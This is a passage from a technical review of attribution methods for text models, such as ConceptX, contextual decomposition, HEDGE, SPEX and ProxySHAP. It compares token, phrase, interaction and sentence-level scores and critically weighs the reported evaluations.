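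*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) concludes that leading text embedding models capture negation only to a limited extent. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) illustrates the problem with two long sentences about research grants, which differ only in whether more funding "may" or "may very well" be available. Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one raised it to 0.98. A prompt word that reverses the model's answer could therefore get a lower score than one that changes only the answer's phrasing.

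A language model can also judge the meaning. *MaxShapley* (2025) describes a system that splits an answer into key points and has a model judge how well each source supports each point. The paper also reports that comparing token embeddings could not separate similar wording from real relevance. A model judge should handle negation better. However, it measures whether a source supports the answer, and the model being explained might have given the same answer without that source.

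### ConceptX

Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, built a family of methods called ConceptX around embedding similarity. ConceptX works as follows:

1. Pick out the content words in the prompt, such as nouns and verbs, and keep those with many links in ConceptNet, a large database of how concepts relate. These words are the "concepts".
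2. Choose random subsets of the concepts to keep. Delete the others, or replace them with neutral words or antonyms. Words like "the" and "of" stay in place.
3. Run the model on each altered prompt and measure the similarity between its response and a target text.
4. Score each concept as TokenSHAP scores a token, by comparing the average similarity with and without it.

The target text is usually the original response, but it can also be a single word such as "harmful" or "woman". A single-word target lets a user ask which part of a prompt pushed the response towards a particular quality, even if the response never uses that word.

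To test faithfulness, Amara and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring words of each prompt and compared the new response with the original. ConceptX did about as well as TokenSHAP when they kept up to half of the words, and better when they kept more. They suggest that by then ConceptX had restored all the important content words, while TokenSHAP was still missing some. The test uses the same kind of similarity that ConceptX uses to calculate its scores, so it favours methods built on that measure. TokenSHAP also compared responses by their embeddings in these experiments, so the results provide little evidence on whether embeddings make a better target than word counts or log-probability.

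A second test used 240 prompts such as "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO." ConceptX ranked the gender word in its top two more than half the time on all three models, while TokenSHAP did so less than 10% of the time. Part of this gap arises because ConceptX ranks fewer candidates. Only about four words in that prompt could count as concepts, so a random ranking of them would put "woman" in the top two about half the time. ConceptX ranked the gender word first nearly twice as often when the target text was "woman" or "man" as when it was the original response, which is more telling than the gap between the two methods.

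Amara and colleagues also tried to steer responses by changing the top-scoring word. In one experiment, four models judged the sentiment of film reviews, and the researchers deleted the word that each method ranked highest. The table shows the average change in the probability of the original sentiment:

| Word deleted | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-4B | LLaMA-3-3B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.133 | 0.132 | 0.135 | 0.133 |
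| TokenSHAP's top word | 0.236 | 0.333 | 0.128 | 0.348 |
| ConceptX's top word (deletion version) | 0.247 | 0.281 | 0.180 | 0.291 |
| Word named by GPT-4o mini | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.404 | 0.404 |

ConceptX beat TokenSHAP on two models and lost on the other two. Amara and colleagues think the models on which it lost may rely more on words such as "not" and "no", which ConceptX leaves out. But a separate RoBERTa classifier measured these changes, so a method can score well by finding words that carry sentiment in general, whether or not the explained model relied on them. This is clear from the last row, where the words GPT-4o mini named produced the largest changes, although it saw only the review and its label and had no information about how Mistral or Gemma reached their verdicts.

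The other steering experiment is better evidence, because it measured the responses of the model that ConceptX was explaining. The researchers gave Mistral-7B 1,113 prompts designed to get harmful answers, and 46.3% succeeded. Deleting a random word lowered this to 38.3%, deleting TokenSHAP's top word to 31.2%, and deleting ConceptX's to 24.2%. Two simpler approaches did slightly better: deleting the word that GPT-4o mini named as harmful (23.3%) and using a prompt that reminded the model to behave safely (22.3%). A fairer baseline would be to delete a random content word, since removing the subject of a harmful request may be enough to make it harmless.

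ConceptX scores the effect of input "concepts" on a whole response rather than on single tokens, but each concept is a single content word, so its input units are barely larger than tokens. For example, one review in the sentiment data reads "hide new secretions from the parental units". ConceptX treats "parental" and "units" as separate concepts, although together they are a joking term for parents.

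## Why do token scores miss the meaning of phrases?

In the earlier "not interesting" example, the model's score for "positive" is +2 for "interesting" alone, −0.5 for "not" alone and −1.5 for the phrase. "Interesting" is strongly positive by itself, "not" does little by itself, and the phrase is negative because "not" reverses "interesting". The Shapley values are +0.5 for "interesting" and −2 for "not". They add up to the phrase's score, but they make the phrase look like a mildly positive word next to a very negative one.

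The interaction is the phrase's score minus the two words' separate scores:

−1.5 − 2 − (−0.5) = −1.5 − 2 + 0.5 = −3.

The Shapley calculation gives half of this −3 to each word, so "interesting" gets 2 − 1.5 = +0.5 and "not" gets −0.5 − 1.5 = −2. Those two numbers are not enough to recover the −3. A second model could score "interesting" at +0.5, "not" at −2 and the phrase at −1.5, which is the sum of the two word scores. In that model, "not" is a negative word like "dull", and "not bad" would score lower than "bad". Yet its Shapley values for "not interesting" are also +0.5 and −2.

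The phrase "very little positive", from Huang and Chan's example of a negative film review, raises the same problem. Most methods marked "positive" or words near it, which makes little sense as a reason for a negative verdict. Grad-ELLM marked the whole phrase, but it still scores each token separately, so the marks don't show that "very little" reverses "positive". A single chosen example also doesn't show how often token methods miss such phrases.

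### What should a phrase score measure?

A removal method can delete a whole phrase at once and measure how far the target score drops. This captures whatever the words in the phrase do together, but the result still depends on the rest of the sentence. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, ask phrase scores to have two properties:

- **Non-additivity:** the score of a phrase is not the sum of its words' scores.
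- **Context independence:** the score of a phrase stays the same when the words around it change.

Non-additivity should mean that a method allows a phrase's score to differ from the sum of its tokens' scores. Taken literally, it requires them to differ, which is too strong because the effects of "warm" and "funny" may well add up.

The case for context independence is that measuring what a combination adds requires knowing what each part contributes on its own. The leave-one-out scores of −1 and −3.5 each depend on the other word being present. Subtracting both from the phrase's score of −1.5 gives an interaction of +3, which has the wrong sign. Subtracting the words' separate scores of +2 and −0.5 instead gives the correct interaction of −3.

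But a phrase's role often depends on its context. "For a long time" is praise in "I will remember it for a long time" and a complaint in "nothing happens for a long time". A score that ignores context averages over such cases and may come out near zero, which fits neither sentence. Jin and colleagues would capture the difference in the score of a larger phrase, such as "nothing happens for a long time". This works if the explanation includes that larger phrase and the reader looks at it. They also accept that their scores measure a model's average behaviour with a phrase, not its behaviour in one text. Context independence therefore seems right for measuring what a combination adds, but wrong as a general requirement, because someone who asks why a model rejected a particular review wants to know what the phrase did there.

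### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition, which scores any chosen phrase by following its contribution through an LSTM. Leaving out the network's constant terms, it works like this:

1. Split every number inside the network into β + γ, where β comes from the phrase alone and γ is everything else. At the input, words in the phrase count as β and all other words as γ.
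2. Where the network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, multiply β and γ separately.
3. Where it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the text, expand the product and leave only β₁β₂ with the phrase. If the quantities are 2 + 1 and 3 + 1, the product is 12 and the phrase keeps 2 × 3 = 6. The other 6 involves outside words, so it goes to γ.
4. Where it applies a curved function σ, average the phrase's effect with and without the other words: β′ = ½[σ(β + γ) − σ(γ)] + ½[σ(β) − σ(0)].
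5. Multiply the final β by the output weights to get the phrase's score.

The third step makes the scores non-additive, because the product of two words' contributions counts towards the phrase that contains both, but not towards either word alone.

Murdoch and colleagues tried contextual decomposition on a review containing "used to be my favorite". The phrase is negative, although "favorite" is a strongly positive word. Integrated Gradients, leave-one-out and two other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, which shows how the two parts combine into a negative phrase.

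They also compared its scores for single words with the coefficients of a simple linear classifier. On film reviews the correlation was 0.76, against 0.72 for Integrated Gradients and at most 0.51 for the others. On the longer Yelp reviews it was 0.52, within the 0.34 to 0.56 range of the other methods. The scores therefore match the words' usual sentiment, but this is weak evidence of faithfulness because the LSTM may use a word differently from a linear classifier.

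The label "from the phrase alone" is also not quite accurate. Jin and colleagues point out that γ appears in the formula of the fourth step, so the outside words still influence β. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) adds that contextual decomposition can't compute a phrase's exact effect, because it approximates the curved functions by sums. The method also divides credit between the phrase and its interactions with other words with some error.

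### Building a tree from the words up

Contextual decomposition scores a phrase that someone has already chosen. A 20-word sentence has 210 possible phrases of one or more neighbouring words, so a reader needs help deciding which to look at. *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) proposes agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which selects phrases and arranges them in a tree. The paper also adapts the scoring rules to other kinds of network.

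ACD first scores every word and puts the highest-scoring ones into the tree. It then tries extending each by one neighbouring word, and ranks the longer phrases by how much the extra word changes the score. It adds the highest-ranked phrases to the tree and repeats the process until it has used every word. In "not very good", ACD first joins "very" to "good", which makes a very positive phrase, and then adds "not", which turns it negative.

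A tree like this can show where a model went wrong. One film review said "a great ensemble cast" couldn't "lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary", but an LSTM classified it as positive. In the ACD tree, the first part was correctly scored as positive and the second, which included the "n't", as negative. The score became positive only where the two parts joined, so Singh and colleagues conclude that the LSTM had learned a false positive interaction between them. A list of word scores could not have shown where the error arose.

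They also asked people to compare explanations. To create a worse model, they randomized 25% of an LSTM's weights, which lowered its accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. They report that ACD helped people identify the more accurate model, and that people ranked it as more trustworthy than earlier methods. The trust ranking is less informative than the identification result, because a convincing tree could also make people trust a bad model.

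### Sampling the words around a phrase

Jin and colleagues designed sampling and occlusion, or SOC, to come closer to context independence. It scores a phrase as follows:

1. Remove the words near the phrase, and use a small language model to fill the gaps with other likely words.
2. Run the classifier on the new sentence, then again with the phrase replaced by padding symbols, and record the difference.
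3. Repeat with other replacement words and average the differences.

Suppose SOC scores "interesting" in "not interesting", and the language model generates "very", "rather" and "not" as the word before it. Suppose also that removing "interesting" lowers the score by 3 after "very" and by 1 after "rather", but raises it by 1 after "not". SOC averages these changes and gives "interesting" (3 + 1 − 1)/3 = +1. Leave-one-out gives it −1 because it uses only the original "not".

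Jin and colleagues replaced 10 nearby words and used 20 samples, which took 40 classifier runs per phrase. Words further away stayed in place, so the scores were only partly independent of context. Replacing more words helped at first and then stopped making a difference, which fits their view that words rarely interact with distant ones. That may be true of single sentences about films, but it is less likely in a long document.

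The main test used film-review sentences in which people had rated the sentiment of every phrase. The classifiers never saw these phrase ratings. Jin and colleagues also tested SCD, their version of contextual decomposition with the same kind of sampling added. The table shows how well each method's phrase scores correlated with the ratings:

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.66 | 0.56 |
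| SCD | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| GradSHAP (an additive gradient method) | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Giving the model only the phrase | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Replacing the phrase with padding | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| ACD | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.31 | 0.47 |

SOC had the best result on BERT. GradSHAP, an additive method, almost matched SCD there and did far better than contextual decomposition and ACD, which were designed for phrases. So a method's phrase scores aren't good just because it is non-additive. On the LSTM, SOC was no better than giving the model the phrase and reading its output. The test measures agreement with people, so it is mainly a test of plausibility.

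In a separate experiment, people ranked explanations of BERT's predictions by how much each would make them trust the model. SOC ranked significantly above ACD and GradSHAP. In one explanation, SOC identified "a breath of fresh air" as a positive phrase within a negative sentence.

### Splitting a text from the top down

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) introduces HEDGE, which builds its tree in the opposite direction, starting with the whole text. It cuts the text where the interaction between the two sides is weakest, then keeps cutting at the weakest point in the remaining pieces until only single words are left. Phrases whose words depend strongly on each other stay together longest.

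To measure the interaction between two pieces, HEDGE runs the model with both, with each one alone and with neither, and averages the result over versions that include or leave out nearby pieces. Chen and colleagues do this because they think interactions depend closely on context. But HEDGE scores each piece without its context, by taking the model's output for the predicted label when given only that piece and subtracting its highest output for any other label.

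Chen and colleagues give the example of the negative review "a waste of good performance". LIME gives the most weight to "waste", contextual decomposition to "waste of", and HEDGE to "waste of good". Only HEDGE shows the positive word "good" as part of a negative phrase. When they built the tree from the bottom up with the same interaction scores, "waste" and "good" were joined only at the top. They think this is because early mistakes in joining many small pieces carry over into later steps.

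HEDGE can also compare two models. BERT correctly classified a review containing "not a bad" as positive, while an LSTM classified it as negative. The tree for BERT kept "not a bad" together as a positive phrase. The tree for the LSTM showed no link between "not" and "bad", and "bad" pushed the prediction toward negative.

Chen and colleagues tested HEDGE with an LSTM, BERT and a convolutional network on two datasets of film reviews, one short and one long. In a deletion test that removed the 20% of words ranked most important, HEDGE did best on all three models and both datasets. For BERT, the predicted label's probability fell by an average of 0.479 on short reviews and 0.411 on long ones, compared with 0.464 and 0.355 for the next best methods. This test used only the single-word scores at the bottom of the tree, so it doesn't show that the phrases are right.

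A second test does involve phrases. It scatters the words of the highest-scoring phrase at random through the sentence and measures how far the probability of the original prediction falls. For the LSTM, the probability fell by an average of 0.020 and 0.050 on the two datasets with HEDGE's phrases, compared with 0.015 and 0.038 with ACD's. For BERT, it fell by 0.124 and 0.103 with HEDGE's phrases. BERT's predictions therefore depended more than the LSTM's on these words being together and in order. But scattering the words also disrupts the rest of the sentence, which may account for part of the fall.

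Nine people then tried to guess the LSTM's predictions on 100 reviews from the top feature of each explanation. They guessed correctly 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME, 82% with leave-one-out and 68% with ACD. LIME shows single words, so phrases helped only a little. As in other tests of this kind, people could also have guessed the prediction from a phrase's obvious sentiment. With HEDGE's explanations of BERT, the most accurate of the three models, the share of correct guesses fell to 75%.

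### Scoring pairs and larger groups

Trees contain only phrases of neighbouring words, but words can also interact at a distance, as "if" and "then" do. A Shapley interaction score measures the interaction between any two inputs, i and j:

Iᵢⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)].

As with Shapley values for single words, v(S) is the target score when only the inputs in S are present. The second bracket is the joint effect of i and j minus their separate effects, with S as the context. The formula averages this over every set S that contains neither i nor j. The phrase "not interesting" has no other words, so S can only be the empty set, its weight is 1, and the score is −1.5 − 2 + 0.5 + 0 = −3.

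The same idea extends to three inputs. The three-way effect is the target score for all three, minus the scores for the three pairs, plus the scores for the three single inputs, minus the score for none. It measures what the three inputs do together beyond their single and pairwise effects. In "not very good", for example, it could show whether "not" reverses "very good" as a unit.

The difficulty is the number of groups to score:

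| Inputs | Pairs | Groups of three | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 15,504 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 75 million |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 166 million | about 8.25 trillion |

Each score is also an average over a huge number of contexts. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods that listed every group of inputs could handle only about 20 inputs, or one sentence.

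### SPEX

SPEX avoids scoring every group by assuming that only a few matter. It rests on another way of writing the target score, a Fourier transform, which gives each group of inputs T a coefficient:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ_S (−1)^|S∩T| × f(S).

Here f(S) is the target score when the inputs in S are present, and |S∩T| is how many of them belong to the group T. For "not interesting", the coefficient is −0.25 for "interesting", 1 for "not", −0.75 for the pair and 0 for the empty group. The score of a text is the sum of these coefficients, with the sign changed for each group that has an odd number of members present. With both words present, this gives 0 + 0.25 − 1 − 0.75 = −1.5.

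*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for calculating Shapley values from these coefficients, and it leaves out every group with an even number of members. For two words, each Shapley value is −2 times the word's own coefficient, which gives +0.5 and −2 as before. The pair's coefficient of −0.75 isn't used, so the token scores would be the same if it were 0 or −100.

SPEX finds the large coefficients in four steps:

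1. Run the model on masked copies of the text, chosen in a regular pattern. The pattern sorts all the coefficients into a few hundred buckets, and the outputs reveal the total in each bucket.
2. Look for buckets with only one large coefficient. If few groups matter, there will be many of these.
3. Repeat the runs with the masking of certain inputs reversed. A group's coefficient changes sign if this affects an odd number of its members, so the pattern of sign changes reveals which inputs are in the group. An error-correcting code, of the kind that repairs damaged radio messages, allows for noise.
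4. Subtract the groups found so far from the other buckets, which may leave more buckets with a single large coefficient, and continue until nothing new appears.

With 100 inputs, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to search for groups of up to five. That is a lot for one explanation, but far fewer than the 75 million possible groups.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and on two question-answering datasets with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters. They used the fitted coefficients to predict the target score for 10,000 new masked copies of each text, and measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in the scores that the predictions explain. SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score inputs separately. On texts short enough for older interaction methods to handle, it did about as well as those methods.

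In a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX found the interaction between "never" and "fails", while methods that don't account for interactions gave both words positive scores. One question-answering text had 128 sentences, three of which people had marked as necessary for the answer. SPEX identified those three as the most important group of three.

SPEX also pointed to a possible cause of an error in GPT-4o mini. The researchers changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, then asked whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true or false. The model wrongly chose "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores, while SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the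 model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. The interaction fits that explanation better than the word scores do, but to be confident, one would have to reword the puzzle and see whether the error disappeared.

### ProxySPEX and its successors

ProxySPEX, from many of the same researchers, needs about a tenth as many runs. It uses a second regularity, hierarchy, which means that when a group matters, smaller groups inside it usually matter too. In "not interesting", both the pair and "not" have large coefficients. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 inputs from each of two tasks, sentiment and image captions. They took the groups with the largest coefficients and removed one member at a time. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also in that set.

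ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked copies of a text and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict its outputs. These are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. A tree might first branch on whether "fails" is present and then, if it is, on whether "never" is too, so it can represent the interaction between the two words. The method converts the trees into Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to predict the outputs as well as the full set did.

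Such trees add one question at a time, so they detect interactions most easily when at least one of the words has some effect by itself. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do poorly when a group of words is important but none of its parts is important alone.

On average, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than the LASSO, a linear surrogate that scores inputs separately and gives most of them a score of zero. The tests covered film reviews with DistilBERT, two question-answering datasets with Llama models of 8 billion parameters, and image captions. Removing the inputs selected by ProxySPEX also changed the output over 20% more than removing those selected by the LASSO. The removal result matters because the prediction test used random copies with about half of the input missing, and a method could predict the outputs for those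 copies well without describing what the model does with the intact text.

Even with ten times fewer runs, the amount of computation is large. These tests used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n runs, where n is the number of inputs. That is about 4,000 to 16,000 runs for a 256-word review, and about 770 to 3,100 for a text of 64 sentences with one input per sentence.

Three papers from 2026 support the assumption that few interactions matter. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* reports this pattern in models including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* finds it using 20 inputs for each combination of model and dataset. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* finds that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions reproduce a model's outputs on masked inputs with very little error. But that small percentage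 can still be a long list, since ten inputs have 1,024 possible groups and 3% of those is about 31.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, introduced ProxySHAP, a successor to ProxySPEX. It also fits trees to masked inputs, but calculates interaction scores directly from them, which is much faster when the trees are deep. It can then estimate the trees' errors and correct for them. Across 54 datasets of text, images, tables and other data, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and another leading method, with both few and many runs.

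The correction doesn't always help, because its noise can grow with nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of runs, where n is the number of inputs and k is the size of the largest groups. For groups of three among 100 words, nᵏ⁻¹ is 10,000, and the number of runs should be well above that. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. Accuracy here means closeness to the exact interaction scores, so ProxySHAP reduces the computation needed to estimate those scores but doesn't make them easier to understand.

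Sometimes the interactions aren't needed. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ProxySPEX with a method that ignores interactions for finding the attention heads that a Llama model uses for mathematics. The simpler method did about as well with 300 runs as ProxySPEX did with 500, and it searched all 1,024 heads, while ProxySPEX searched 96. ProxySPEX had a tenth of its usual number of runs, and the test concerned parts of a network rather than parts of a text, but the result is still a reason to try the simpler method first.

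### What can a reader do with interactions?

Interaction scores are hard to interpret because negation and repetition, which are unrelated to a reader, can produce the same score. In "not interesting", the score is −3 because "not" reverses "interesting". Now suppose a review contains "superb" and "brilliant", and each word alone scores +3, but both together also score only +3. The interaction is again 3 − 3 − 3 = −3, this time because the second word repeats the information in the first. To tell the two cases apart, we also need the scores of the separate words and of the whole phrase.

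Explanations can also be too long. A list of 200 coefficients is more than most people will read, and Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to understand than separate scores. A tree that splits a 20-word sentence down to single words has 39 scores, and one for a 300-word review has 599. The top phrases from HEDGE and ACD could be so long that Chen and colleagues limited them to five words before showing them to people. Trees are easier to follow than lists because each branch is a readable phrase, but they can't single out a group of scattered words like "trolley", "pulling" and "lever".

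For a bug that involves one word, token scores take less computation than interactions and are just as informative. Interactions are worth computing when the model's verdict contradicts what the individual words suggest, as with "used to be my favorite" or "very little positive". An explanation could then compare each phrase's score with the sum of its words' separate scores, and show both numbers only for the few phrases where they differ most. For "not interesting" these would be −1.5 and +1.5, which shows that the model treats the phrase as a negation.

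## Are sentences better units than tokens?

One way to score a sentence is to remove whole sentences, in different combinations, and measure how the target score changes. This gives direct scores. The other is to score every token and add up the scores within each sentence, which gives summed scores. Direct and summed scores can differ even if every calculation is exact.

### Removing sentences or adding up tokens

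Suppose someone gives a model the text "Entry is free for pensioners; the pension age is 66. Ana is 67." and asks whether Ana has to pay. Suppose also that the target score is 1 if the tokens "pensioners", "66" and "67" are all present, and 0 otherwise.

If we add tokens one at a time, the target score rises from 0 to 1 when we add the last of these three. Each is equally likely to be last, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The first sentence contains two of these tokens, so its summed score is 2/3, and the second sentence's is 1/3. To find the direct scores, we add whole sentences instead. Whichever sentence we add second raises the target score to 1, so each gets 1/2.

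Both results are valid because they measure different things. Direct scores measure how much each sentence contributes when it is either kept whole or removed. Summed scores measure how much the words in each sentence contribute when any word can be removed on its own. Someone deciding which sentences to keep in a prompt needs direct scores, while someone looking for where a text's influential words are concentrated may prefer summed scores.

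If a group of tokens has an effect only when all of them are present, summing token scores gives each sentence credit in proportion to how many of those tokens it contains, while scoring sentences directly gives equal credit to every sentence that contains any of them. For example, if one sentence contains nine of these tokens and another contains one, the summed scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and the direct scores are 0.5 each. If each sentence contains only one of the tokens, the two methods give the same scores.

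Summed scores and sentence scores also agree when sentences don't interact at all. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove this in *groupShapley* for groups of inputs of any kind, provided that the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. They say these conditions rarely hold in practice. They also see no reason to prefer summed scores, which take longer to compute and are not true Shapley values for the groups, but that claim is too strong if the question is about words.

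Some methods average the token scores in a sentence instead of adding them. For every pair of sentences, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* averages the influence of each token in one on each token in the other. Averaging stops long sentences from scoring highly just because they are long, but it can reverse the ranking that sums would give. If one token in a 20-token sentence scores 0.8 and the rest score 0, while every token in a three-token sentence scores 0.2, the long sentence has the higher sum (0.8 against 0.6) but the short one has the higher average (0.2 against 0.04).

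Removal methods often score larger segments, while gradient methods start from individual numbers in the embeddings, so two methods could differ simply because they use different units. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read both the text and the appearance of documents, therefore combines all scores over the same segments before comparing methods.

### Why remove whole sentences?

The most obvious advantage of sentences is that there are fewer combinations to try. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* gives figures for Wikipedia passages that average 138 words and about five sentences. Such a passage has more than 10⁴¹ subsets of words but only about 34 subsets of sentences. Twenty runs of the model cover 58% of the sentence subsets and practically none of the word subsets.

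Removing a sentence also leaves more natural text than removing scattered words. The same paper removed either one random sentence or the same number of random words from 10,000 Wikipedia snippets. The distance between BERT's representations of the altered texts and those of the originals, compared as groups, was 4.1 after removing sentences and 8.6 after removing words. A classifier used to distinguish altered texts from originals did little better than guessing when a sentence was missing, except with RoBERTa's representations.

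The paper then tested a sentence-removal method called GUTEK against summed LIME scores. The task was to decide whether a passage answers a question, and the correct explanation was the sentence containing the answer. With ten samples each, GUTEK scored 88.6 out of 100 for finding that sentence and LIME scored 37.7. With 100 samples, LIME scored 58.0. Using sentences instead of tokens may not explain the whole gap, because GUTEK also samples differently, starting with copies of the passage with the fewest sentences removed. The test also assumes that the classifier relied on the sentence containing the answer.

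*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found something similar in models that classify recordings. On tasks that depend on words, removing the sound of a whole word at once gave much more reliable scores than scoring finer slices and combining their scores.

Sentences can also be easier to interpret. In one film review from the GUTEK paper, LIME highlighted only "worst", while GUTEK highlighted the whole sentence, which made it clear that the reviewer meant the worst villain and not the worst screenplay. But the classifier in this example used only word counts, so it could not account for what "worst" referred to. Seeing the whole sentence helped readers understand the review, but it could also mislead them into thinking the classifier had understood the phrase.

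### Do sentence scores stay the same after retraining?

Zafar and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of the two units. They used four classifiers (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) and three datasets:

- **Film reviews:** 50,000 reviews, positive or negative, with an average of 232 words and 10 sentences.
- **Medical abstracts:** 14,438 abstracts, each about one of five kinds of condition, with an average of 184 words and 8 sentences.
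- **Wikipedia articles:** 41,460 articles, promotional or neutral in tone, with an average of 2,603 words and 117 sentences.

In the main test, they trained each classifier twice from different random starting weights. On film reviews and Wikipedia articles, the two copies gave the same answer at least 96% of the time, so one might hope that their explanations would match too. For each text, the researchers took the top quarter of tokens or sentences from each copy, then divided the number of units in both lists by the number in either. The table shows the median advantage of direct sentence scores over token scores, in percentage points, using SHAP:

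| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 20 | 5 | 14 | 22 |
| Medical abstracts | 15 | 11 | 9 | 17 |
| Wikipedia articles | −25 | −19 | −25 | −4 |

Sentences did better in 8 of 12 cases, but tokens did better in all four on Wikipedia. It isn't clear why. The Wikipedia articles are more than ten times as long as the other texts, which may be part of the reason, but they also differ in subject and task. With summed SHAP scores, sentences again did better in 8 of 12 cases, this time including two of the four on Wikipedia.

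The researchers also ran SHAP ten times on the same text and model. Scores computed by removing whole sentences were more stable than token scores in all 12 cases, by 12 to 67 points, largely because there are fewer sentences to combine. A ten-sentence review has 1,024 subsets of sentences, and the program took about 2,000 samples, so chance had little effect. When the researchers instead summed the token scores in each sentence, the sums were less stable than the token scores in 8 of 12 cases and more stable in only 3. Displaying token scores by sentence therefore doesn't provide the stability that comes from removing whole sentences.

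A randomization test compared each trained classifier with a copy whose final layers had random weights. With SHAP, the top sentences overlapped less than the top tokens in 10 of 12 cases, which counts in favour of sentences. But low overlap is more likely to occur by chance when the lists are short. Two independent random picks of two sentences from the same ten have none in common 62% of the time, whereas two random quarters of a 232-word review almost always share some words.

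Sentence scores gave weaker results with Integrated Gradients, where they have to be sums of token scores. They agreed more than token scores did across retrained models in 7 of 12 cases, with one tie. But they also overlapped more than token scores did between the trained model and the partly random one in 10 of 12 cases. The advantage of sentences therefore depends on the explanation method.

Zafar and colleagues also removed the highest-scoring units until the prediction changed. For BERT on film reviews, they had to remove 15% of the text when using tokens, 61% when using sentences scored directly, and 68% when using sentences scored by summing their token scores. Deleting a sentence also deletes its neutral words, so comparing sentences with tokens is not quite fair. Comparing the two kinds of sentence score is fairer, and direct scores did better in all 12 cases.

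### Do highlighted sentences help people more?

Zafar and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to label film reviews and Wikipedia articles. One group saw plain text, another saw the top words highlighted, and a third saw the top sentences highlighted. Both kinds of highlighting covered 10% of the text, so the researchers cut sentences short where necessary. Participants had to give the correct label rather than guess BERT's prediction, so the study measured how useful the highlights were, not how faithful.

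| Highlights | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on Wikipedia | Average time on Wikipedia (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.62 | 2,292 |
| Words | 0.80 | 0.61 | 3,134 |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 0.65 | 2,047 |

People did better with sentences than with words on both datasets, but neither difference was significant at the paper's own threshold of 0.017, which corrects for multiple comparisons (p = 0.03 for film reviews and 0.10 for Wikipedia). The paper nevertheless describes sentences as significantly more effective.

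The evidence is probably even weaker than those p-values suggest. Each person judged 50 texts, so a group with 750 judgements contained only about 15 people. The statistical test treated every judgement as independent, although one careless or skilled person could affect 50 of them. The times on Wikipedia also varied widely within each group.

People classified film reviews most accurately without highlights. Zafar and colleagues suggest that highlights may help only when a task is difficult. Most people can already tell whether a review is positive, so highlights may distract them. Recognising a promotional article is harder, so highlighting a whole sentence may help, even though highlighting scattered words doesn't.

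### Words and sentences in generated answers

The studies above used classifiers, whereas Cohen-Wang and colleagues studied models that write answers from a supplied text. They applied ContextCite, their linear surrogate method, to both words and sentences, and used LDS to measure how well its scores predicted the effects of removing them. ContextCite matched or beat the other methods they tested at both levels, but its LDS was lower for words than for sentences.

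ContextCite may work better with sentences than with words for two reasons. First, an answer may depend on many words but only a few sentences. ContextCite looks for a short list of important units, and it needs more samples when the list is long. Second, words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do, as in "not interesting", and a linear surrogate can't represent such interactions.

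Both reasons are plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish either, because the datasets were different. The word-level test used DROP, a set of questions that often require counting or arithmetic. The sentence-level tests used news summaries and other sets of questions. Answers to DROP questions may be harder to explain at any level. To separate the effect of the unit from the effect of the dataset, one would have to score words and sentences on the same answers.

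The word scores could still be useful. In one example from DROP, a model listed the field goals in an American football game, and the highest score went to the number "26" in a mention of a 26-yard field goal. A score for the whole sentence would not have picked out the number.

### How a long text can hide a few decisive tokens

Averaging token scores becomes more of a problem as the unit gets longer, because many low scores can outweigh a few high ones. This effect is called dilution. If three tokens in a 500-token document score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.006. A second document of the same length, in which every token scores 0.01, has a higher average although none of its tokens matters much. Adding the scores instead doesn't help, because the second document's sum is 5 and the first's is 3.

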